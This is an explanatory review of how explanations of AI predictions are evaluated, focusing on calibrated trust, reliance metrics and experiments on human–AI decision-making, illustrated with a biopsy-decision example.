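# What makes an explanation of an AI prediction effective: calibrated trust, insight and ethical decisions as criteria

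## Explanations of AI predictions and the three criteria for judging them

An explanation of an AI prediction is information given to a person, beyond the prediction itself, about why a model made the prediction or how the model works. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a probability of cancer. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from those numbers. The field that tries to supply these reasons in a usable form is called explainable AI, or XAI. The field is loosely defined, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers only a model's processes or internals, from a broad sense, which covers any explanatory information about the model. The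 broad sense is the practical one for someone who has to act on a prediction, since the model's record on similar cases may help as much as an account of its internal workings.

A doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy, which removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. A model estimates a 70 percent probability of cancer from the patient's scan and record. The doctor is the decision-maker, and the model's prediction is only advice. An unnecessary biopsy would cause the patient pain and worry, and a missed cancer could be fatal. What could the system show the doctor besides the number?

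### Kinds of explanation

One kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for data close to this patient's, and the weights serve as the explanation. Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each by its average effect on the output. Suppose the model gives 20 percent when it has neither the size of a lump nor its outline, 50 percent with the size alone, 30 percent with the outline alone and 70 percent with both. Size adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 35. The outline scores 15, and the two scores add up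 to the full rise of 50 points. For images, the scores usually take the form of a heat map, or saliency map, computed from how sharply the output responds to each pixel. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warns that such a map holds only for the exact input, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

The system could instead show similar past cases. A neural network turns each scan into a list of internal numbers before it produces an output. Software can compare this patient's list with those of earlier patients and show the closest matches, along with their biopsy results. Doctors already argue this way when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

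A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the lump had measured 8 millimetres instead of 14, the model would have put the probability of cancer below the clinic's threshold for ordering a biopsy. A search procedure finds such an explanation by trying altered inputs and keeping the smallest change that crosses the threshold. The result describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that a smaller lump would have been harmless.

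If the adviser is a language model, the doctor can ask it to explain its prediction. The model generates this self-explanation like any other text, piece by piece from what came before, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the 70 percent. Text explanations had this weakness before chatbots. Lipton describes a system in which one program chose actions and a second, trained on human players' remarks, put the strategy into words. Lipton cautions that such explanations may misdescribe the choices even when they sound plausible.

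To describe a network's internal features, researchers look for a unit, or a pattern across many units, that becomes active on a recognisable kind of input, and give it a label such as "jagged outline". They then report which labelled features were active for this patient. Some engineers build the labels in from the start with concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from a layer of named concepts.

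Any of these can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the doctor, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the prediction.

### What people want from an explanation

Developers normally judge a model by testing it on new cases and counting how often it is right, which requires only the predictions and the correct answers. Lipton reasoned that when people also ask for an explanation, they must want something that matters once the model is in use but that test accuracy does not capture. A hiring algorithm, for instance, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to express ethics or legality as a quantity for a computer to maximise.

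Lipton grouped the reasons researchers give for wanting interpretable models under five headings, beginning with trust. A user may care how often a model is right and also "for which examples it is right". If trust depended only on overall performance, a good test score would be enough and no explanation would be needed. Doctors lose no accuracy by relying on a model that errs only on scans they would also misread, but a model with the same overall score needs a human check if it misreads scans that any doctor would read correctly.

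Causality is the hope that a model will point to causes in the world. Models learn associations, and an explanation can turn an association into a hypothesis to test by experiment, but it cannot prove that hypothesis. Transferability concerns whether the pattern a model learned will still hold where people use it. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

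Lipton's heading of informativeness covers models that inform human decisions rather than make them. A doctoral student who asks an adviser where to publish gets little from just the name of a conference, however good the adviser's judgement, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows. The doctor who is told "70 percent" has the same problem. The remaining heading is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and a high accuracy score gives little assurance that such a model does not discriminate by race.

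The three criteria for an effective explanation are calibrated trust, insight and more ethical decisions. They adapt trust, informativeness and fair decision-making from Lipton's list. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable the system is, so an explanation that merely raises trust may fail this criterion. Insight divides informativeness into information about a single prediction and information about the model's internals. Lipton was concerned with whether people could check that an algorithm's decisions were acceptable, while the ethical criterion is whether people make less biased decisions with the algorithm's help.

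The three criteria leave out causality because it concerns the disease, not the advice. They partly cover transferability, since a doctor who learns that the model relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner has gained an insight and a reason to trust the model less elsewhere. They don't cover some other goals at all. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 contributions and expanded the list to nine goals, adding confidence in the model's stability, accessibility to non-experts, interactivity and privacy. Papers cited informativeness most often, and only one cited privacy. The criteria also barely address the patient or rejected job applicant who may want grounds for contesting a decision. Lipton observed that contesting a decision requires an explanation whose claims can be shown to be false, and a way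 to change the decision if they are.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from much the same gap as Lipton, which they called incompleteness. They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what a system should do. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its errors do little harm or long use has shown that it works. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's position is, but nobody can list every way in which a system that advises on biopsies might fail.

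Doshi-Velez and Kim then sorted the ways of testing explanations by how closely each test resembles the real decision. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task. For example, doctors would diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers would count the missed cancers and needless biopsies. An important baseline, in their view, is how much another person's explanation helps with the same task.

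Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. It often uses laypeople because doctors are expensive and hard to recruit. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for an explanation's quality. The formula might count the features an explanation mentions, or measure how far the model's confidence falls when software blanks out the pixels that the explanation ranked highest. Such formulas cost little to use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure in question. The pixel test shows the danger of skipping that validation. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that an explanation can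 score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The model's confidence then falls because the image is damaged, whether or not those pixels mattered.

User satisfaction is also a proxy, even though measuring it involves real people. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim a US state pension. A third saw only the correct answers, another third also got informative explanations (this person will live long, so filing later raises the monthly payments), and the rest got placebo explanations, which looked like explanations but added no information. On a later test without help, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Yet the informative and placebo groups were equally satisfied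 with the AI agent.

These results call for caution because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and because the informative group's errors were smaller than those of the group given no explanation by a margin just short of statistical significance. The informative group did, however, earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. In an earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared messages that named the tactic with messages that only praised the move, and the informative ones again led to better play on the test.

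Users can be more satisfied with an explanation that leaves them less able to catch the AI's mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether a plate of food exceeded a given share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. The explanation was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or a set of four plates it counted as similar. Of the 65 participants who saw both kinds, 63 percent preferred the AI with the ingredient lists, and they trusted it more. When the advice was wrong, however, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the similar plates and 48 percent with the lists.

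The same team ran a human-grounded version in which 183 other people had to predict the AI's answer. These participants preferred the similar plates instead, and their accuracy was identical with both kinds of explanation, so the simplified task would have hidden the difference that mattered. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, because people must study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can skip it and accept the advice when making a decision.

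The mismatch also occurs in reverse. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved task performance but received the lowest satisfaction ratings of the styles compared.

### How far the field is from agreed standards

Researchers rarely test AI explanations on people at all. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7 percent) had tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search caught only papers that mention such a test in their title or abstract. An earlier review they cite found user evaluations in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

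In spring 2025, researchers from AI and human–computer interaction met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design evaluations that others could reuse. As they report in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), one participant, Timo Speith, had counted nearly 250 properties proposed in 160 publications for evaluating explainable AI, many of them overlapping or synonymous. The group's initial list of criteria was mostly technical, and it omitted or poorly defined calibrated trust, reliance and the joint performance of human and AI. The group insisted on separating trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of following advice. Observers can measure reliance, but there is no single established way to measure trust.

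The participants disagreed about what an explanation is. The report includes fidelity as a criterion, meaning that an explanation should accurately reflect the model's decision process. But Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. A sound argument for a biopsy helps the doctor check that conclusion, but only an account of the model's actual process can reveal that the model relied on the scanner's mark.

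The seminar made the most progress on detailed study designs. In one proposed experiment, a nurse must choose which of ten patients gets the only free intensive-care bed. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees a model's ranking of the patients by urgency, which is right in 80 percent of cases, and chooses again. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see counterfactuals or feature attributions. Researchers would then count how often nurses follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). This design would not suit every use. For an auditor checking a system for fairness or safety, the group considered reliance irrelevant and prioritized the auditor's understanding and the explanation's fidelity.

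*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) draws eleven criteria from fifteen surveys but finds no threshold for acceptable quality. A study can therefore show that one explanation calibrates trust better than another without showing that either is good enough.

Little of this has changed since. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys in 2026 and found researchers using the same names for different measures. They propose a standard form for researchers to state what a measure is for and how an explanation could score well on it without deserving to. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still lists the lack of scientific consensus and standard procedures among the field's problems. Official documents do not provide these standards either. ISO (2025), the international standards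 body, has published a specification describing approaches to explainability. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis according to which the European Union's AI Act offers only abstract rules that are hard to turn into specific metrics.

### The three criteria

There is no common standard to adopt, so the three criteria need their own definitions. Each uses as its baseline a decision-maker who sees only the prediction, without an explanation.

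An explanation supports calibrated trust if it brings the decision-maker's trust closer to the system's actual reliability, both overall and in individual cases. It gives insight if it provides true, useful information beyond the prediction itself about why the model made that prediction, how the model works internally, or both. It makes decisions more ethical if it makes them depend less on protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, where those attributes should not matter.

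## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See separated trust from reliance in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment such as autopilots. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine lead to trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. For example, a doctor may trust a cancer model but not use it because she has no time to open the program.

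People also rely on advice they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Too much trust and too little can both do harm. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

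Trustworthiness depends on what the person expects of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls such an expectation a contract, and calls a model trustworthy if it can meet it. The contract might be that the model diagnoses correctly, or that it is equally accurate for men and women. Lipton gives the example of models that forecast crime to help police decide where to patrol. Someone might trust such a model to predict accurately but not to correct for racial bias in its training data.

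### Calibration overall and case by case

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. Besides calibration, they consider two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its condition at a particular time.

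Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 scans. It is right on 69 of the 75 sharp scans (92 percent) and 11 of the 25 blurred ones (44 percent). A doctor who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time, whatever the scan, has calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but she trusts it too little on sharp scans and far too much on blurred ones. To be calibrated case by case, her trust has to rise and fall with the model's chance of being right.

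Lipton thought it mattered which examples a model gets right. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. If its errors follow no pattern, nobody should use it. But an explanation might reveal that the model is usually right about one part of the population and usually wrong about another. A loan officer would then know when to believe the model, even though its overall accuracy had not changed. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

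Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern to learn. If all the errors are random, no explanation can calibrate trust case by case, and the best policy is to always follow the model if it is more accurate than the person on average and never follow it if it is less accurate.

### Warranted trust and two hard cases

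Trust can match a system's reliability by accident. Jacovi and Miller therefore add the condition that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness caused it. They test this by asking whether trust would change if the model's ability to keep its contract changed. If a doctor trusts a model because its program has a polished interface, making the model worse would not lower her trust, so the trust is unwarranted.

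Now suppose the doctor expects the model to be right only 60 percent of the time, when it is actually right 80 percent of the time. A designer adds a placebo explanation, a heat map that colours random pixels, and the doctor's expectation rises to 80 percent. Has the placebo calibrated her trust?

It has, if judged by the match alone. Jacovi and Miller would call her new trust unwarranted, though they note that it will not be betrayed, since the model is that good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also accepts that appropriate trust need not be warranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) is less clear. Its two-by-two table classes trust in a trustworthy system as warranted, but its text also requires that trustworthiness cause the trust, so the placebo case counts as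 warranted only under the table.

Testing the same placebo with a bad model reduces this difficulty. If the doctor again starts at 60 percent and the model is right only half the time, the heat map raises her expectation to 80 percent and widens the gap between her expectation and the model's accuracy from 10 points to 30. With the good model, the gap closed from 20 points to none. The average gap over the two models is therefore 15 points with or without the placebo. The placebo also raises her trust as much on blurred scans as on sharp ones. An explanation method should therefore count as calibrating trust only if it does so for both good and bad models, and for single cases as well as overall.

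Jacovi and Miller propose measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse, better or perfect, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. However, participants would need some way to notice that the model had changed. If they see only a handful of cases and never learn the right answers, their trust may stay the same because they lack evidence, not because they find the interface appealing.

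In the other hard case, a person follows good advice for a bad reason. For example, a doctor decides against a biopsy, then changes her mind when the model recommends one because the program looks expensive. The patient turns out to have cancer, so anyone who scores only the doctor's behaviour will record a success.

Over many cases, her reason for trusting the program would usually become apparent, because she would accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. But a bad reason can lead to good results for a long time. Jacovi and Miller point out that a large budget pays for both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. The doctor would do well until she met a polished program with a poor model. To detect trust that rests on a bad reason, researchers have to vary the model's quality while keeping the interface the same.

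The reverse can also happen, as when a doctor follows the model on a sharp scan because she knows it is right on 92 percent of them, but it is wrong on this one. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. The doctor fails the outcome-graded standard because the advice was wrong, but passes the strategy-graded one because the model was the better bet when she decided. Calibrated trust matches the model's chance of being right, so it belongs with strategy-graded reliance.

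### Is trust the right yardstick?

The patient benefits from the right decision about the biopsy, whatever the doctor felt about the model. Many researchers conclude that explanations should be judged by task performance, not trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments published up to 2025, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Schemmer and colleagues trace an older version of this argument to automation research from 2008. If a machine is right 99 percent of the time and the person 50 percent, always relying on the machine is appropriate because it produces the best results.

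Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding test for an explanation. A doctor who makes the right decision for 70 of 100 patients alone, and for 79 with the help of a model that would get 80 right by itself, fails the test despite the improvement. Still, letting the model decide would have given one more patient the right decision.

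There are two replies to the objection. First, a performance score does not show how the person reached it. The worked example below includes two doctors with identical scores who need opposite kinds of help. Second, a score describes performance with one model on one set of cases, but the doctor takes her attitude with her to the next model or set of cases. Someone who accepts every recommendation performs exactly as well as the model, so they do well only while the model does. The crew of the Royal Majesty also did well while their navigation system worked. Lee and See think trust matters most when fully understanding the machine is impractical and no procedure covers the situation.

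The replies justify measuring trust only alongside performance. If an explanation changes a trust score but no decisions, it has not yet helped the patient, so a study that can score decisions should do so.

Another objection is that someone who keeps checking a system does not trust it. Lee and See quote a definition by Roger Mayer and colleagues, then the most widely used, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". They add that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. On this view, a doctor who can use an explanation to verify each recommendation does not need to trust the system, and "calibrated trust in single cases" just means checking.

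Under Mayer's definition, a person can trust a system and still check it, because trust is the willingness to depend on the system whether or not one can monitor it. More importantly, checking is rarely complete. A heat map may let the doctor confirm that the model responded to the lump, but not that it gave the lump's outline the right weight. She still depends on the model for whatever she cannot check. Her time is also limited, and how far she trusts the model on a given kind of scan determines where she spends it.

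The objection does hold, though, where people can check an AI's answer easily and completely. Jacovi and Miller argue that there is no trust without risk, so asking people whether they trust an AI on a question they can easily answer themselves does not measure trust. They examined ERASER, a collection of seven language tasks that researchers use to test explanations, and judged that only two or three took enough work and had serious enough consequences for trust to matter.

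### Questionnaires and stated confidence

Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had people use an AI's advice to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, then rate four statements from 1 to 7. One was "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Another was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind," which fits a human adviser better than a program that classifies reviews. Answers to the four statements were consistent with one another, which suggests that they measure a single attitude.

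A rating of this kind has no unit in common with the system's reliability, so it cannot show whether the level of trust is correct. For example, we cannot tell whether an average rating of 4.4 out of 7 is too high or too low for a system that is right 86 percent of the time. The questionnaire can show whether trust rose or fell, and in the experiment that Jacovi and Miller propose, it could show whether trust follows the model's quality. People usually fill it in once, at the end, so it doesn't measure their trust in individual cases.

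Self-reported reliance on an AI predicts behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in this behaviour. Reported reliance correlated more weakly, at 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less.

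Stated confidence solves the problem of units. Researchers ask, before each answer is known, how likely the advice is to be right, then group the cases by the probability people gave and compare it with the share that were right. For the model with sharp and blurred scans:

- A doctor who says 80 percent every time has no gap overall, but her answers do not distinguish one scan from another.
- A doctor who says 92 percent for sharp scans and 44 percent for blurred ones has no gap in either group.
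- A doctor who says 100 percent for half the scans and 60 percent for the rest, when the model is right on 80 percent of each half, has no gap on average. Within each half, she is 20 points out.

The Brier score can distinguish these doctors, whereas the average gap cannot. It codes right advice as 1 and wrong advice as 0, then averages the squared difference between that number and the stated probability, so lower is better. The doctor who says 80 percent every time scores 0.16, the one who separates sharp from blurred scans scores about 0.12, and the one who is off by 20 points in each half scores 0.20.

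Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to people's confidence in their own final decisions. A doctor who is 90 percent sure on average and right 80 percent of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. This calculation requires people to state their confidence as a probability. Schemmer and colleagues recorded confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice, so they could measure how confidence changed but not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

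People do not always act on the probabilities they state. Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No consistent rule connected the estimates to the predictions. So researchers need to measure people's behaviour as well as the probabilities they state.

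### Agreement and changes of mind

Suppose a doctor, Ana, decides whether each of the 100 scans calls for a biopsy, yes or no. She gives her own answer, sees the model's advice and then gives a final answer. Ana's first answer and the model's are both right in 60 cases. Only the model is right in 20, only Ana in 10, and neither in 10. Ana alone would score 70, and the model alone 80. They disagree in 30 cases, because when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. Ana switches to the model's answer in 24 of those 30, and the model is right in 17 of the 24.

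Her final score is 80: 60 cases where she and the model were both right, 17 where she rightly switched to the model's answer, and 3 where she rightly kept her own. This is no better than she would have done by always following the model.

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Ana's final answer matches the model's in 94 of 100 cases. She initially disagreed with it in 30 cases and switched to its answer in 24 of them, a switch fraction of 80 percent.

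Neither number shows whether she switched in the right cases. Suppose two colleagues, Ben and Carla, start from the same first answers as Ana and also switch 24 times, so their agreement rates are also 94 percent. Ben switches in all 20 cases where the model is right and in 4 where it is wrong, and scores 86. Carla switches in 14 cases where the model is right and in all 10 where it is wrong, and scores 74.

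Counting agreement separately for right and wrong advice is an improvement, but Schemmer and colleagues object that it still mixes errors caused by the AI's advice with errors the person would have made anyway. They consider the difference ethically important. Ana, for example, ends up with the model's answer in 77 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 17 of the 20 where it is wrong, but in 10 of those 17 she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice.

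Their alternative uses only the cases where the advice could have changed the result. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after getting right advice. For Ana it is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep against wrong advice, which for Ana is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never does scores the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise RAIR and lower RSR, so researchers need to report both.

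The two measures have drawbacks. They require a first answer without advice, while many real systems show the prediction and the scan together. They also discard most of the data, 70 of Ana's 100 cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 16 reviews, half with right advice. Participants' first answers were wrong on a little under half of the reviews, so each person's RAIR was based on about four. When a question has more than two possible answers, some disagreements count towards neither measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) used both measures with 46 people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart. If a participant said cold, the AI said influenza and the patient had dengue, the case counted towards neither.

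### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Ana got 10 fewer cases right than she could have. She may have switched too often, or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these errors by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right.

With full hindsight, the ideal decision-maker would take the model's answer in the 20 disagreements where the model is right and Ana's in the other 10, and would score 90. That means switching to the model's answer in 67 percent of disagreements. Ana switched in 80 percent, so by this standard she over-relies on the model. Guo and colleagues then require the ideal decision-maker to switch as often as the real person, which for Ana is 24 times. The best it can do is switch in all 20 cases where the model is right and 4 where it is wrong, for a score of 86. Ana therefore loses 4 points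 by switching too often (her reliance loss) and another 6, which brings her to her actual score of 80, by switching in the wrong cases (her discrimination loss).

They then divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the AI could add. This is the best possible score minus the higher of the scores each gets alone, or 90 − 80 = 10. Ana's reliance loss is 4/10, or 0.4, and her discrimination loss is 6/10, or 0.6. These add up to 1, so she gained nothing over the AI alone. A sum below 1 would mean that the person and the AI together scored higher than either alone.

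The table adds a fourth doctor, Dev, who always takes the model's answer. The losses are in points, before the division by 10.

| Doctor | Switches (right / wrong) | Agreement rate | RAIR | RSR | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 / 7 | 94% | 85% | 30% | 80 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 / 4 | 94% | 100% | 60% | 86 | 4 | 0 |
| Carla | 14 / 10 | 94% | 70% | 0% | 74 | 4 | 12 |
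| Dev | 20 / 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Ana and Dev have the same score for different reasons. Dev needs to rely on the model less often. Ana mostly needs to learn which of its answers to doubt, and telling her the model is right 80 percent of the time would not teach her that. Guo and colleagues admit that, in practice, a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Nobody could reach the 90 points without knowing the answers in advance, so Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by sorting similar cases into groups and assuming that the ideal decision-maker knows only how often each party is right in each group.

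Suppose 18 of the 30 disagreements are over sharp scans, and the model is right in 16 of them. The other 12 are over blurred scans, and the model is right in 4. Someone who could see only whether a scan was blurred would follow the model on the sharp scans and Ana on the blurred ones, and would score 60 + 16 + 8 = 84. If that person had to switch to the model's answer 24 times, the best expected score would be 82. Ana now loses 2 points by relying on the model too much and 2 by choosing badly when to switch.

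If the model's errors followed no pattern, the ideal decision-maker would follow the model in every disagreement, because it is right in two out of three. The best expected score would be 80, and Ana, who switched to the model's answer in only 80 percent of disagreements, would be relying on it too little. Whether she relies too much or too little therefore depends on what she could have known about each scan.

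Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments with the upper bound and checked their conclusions against the lower bound. In one, on questions from a law school admission test, most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, although the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

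### What studies measure now

Experimenters have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 studies qualified, most published between 2023 and 2025. Ten counted how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice, regardless of their first answer. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two classified each outcome by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental, using a scheme in which correcting one's own mistake on good advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

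The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies used. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. The imbalance matters because an explanation can eliminate over-reliance by making people reject all advice. If Ana had never switched, she would have shown no over-reliance and scored 70. Ten studies used RAIR, nine used RSR, and eight each used the agreement rate and the switch fraction. The most common attitude question was about confidence, which eight studies included.

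Even over-reliance has no fixed formula. Ana followed wrong advice in 17 of the 20 cases where she received it, or 85 percent. Her first answer was right in 10 of those 20 cases, and she followed the wrong advice in 7 of the 10, or 70 percent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 7 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 23 percent. Readers who compare over-reliance figures from different experiments need to check the denominators.

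The experiments also differ from clinical practice. Twenty of the 22 recruited people without expertise in the task, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty asked participants for an answer both before and after they saw the AI's advice. Most measured reliance in a single session, although trust may change as people gain experience with a system.

Raees and Papangelis found little work on measuring appropriate reliance on generative AI. RAIR, RSR and the two losses all require a known right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. But a doctor who asks a language model to draft a treatment plan may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete a third, and there may be no single correct plan to compare the result with.

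## Experiments on whether explanations calibrate trust

An experiment can show that an explanation calibrates trust only if it compares how people treat right and wrong advice, or advice that is more and less likely to be right. Experiments that do this have usually found that explanations lead people to accept more advice of both kinds.

### Confidence scores and feature attributions

Researchers hoped that feature attributions would help people judge single predictions. When a model is unsure, no feature may stand out, which could warn the user to trust the prediction less. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this idea with online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer, saw the model's and then chose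 between the two, gaining five cents if they were right and losing two if they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose cases spread evenly over the model's range of confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, so the model was right on 75 percent of them. Participants alone were right on 65 percent.

In the first experiment, which had 72 participants, half saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. Participants who did not see it switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who did see it switched much more often when the model was more than 80 percent confident. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide, without seeing the model's answer, whether to hand it the case. This result is good evidence of case-by-case calibration because Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour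 rather than attitude and had checked that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Yet the final decisions were no more accurate. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so participants who rightly doubted its prediction had no better answer. When the model had high confidence, they seldom disagreed with it anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggested that calibrated trust would improve decisions only where people have knowledge that the model lacks.

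In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of SHAP scores instead of the confidence figure. How often they switched no longer depended on the model's confidence, just as in the group that saw only the prediction. But only nine people saw the SHAP scores, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The difference between the SHAP group and the confidence group was still statistically significant, which shows that the chart did less than a plain confidence score to make switching depend on the model's confidence.

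In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran larger experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on these experiments, later stressed that people who saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence did just as well (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023).

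The AI and the participants were about equally accurate, which matters because when an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their scores. In an earlier experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people alone. Explanations improved their decisions, but when Zhang and colleagues separated the results for right and wrong advice, they found that explanations had increased acceptance of both.

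### What the pooled evidence measures

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

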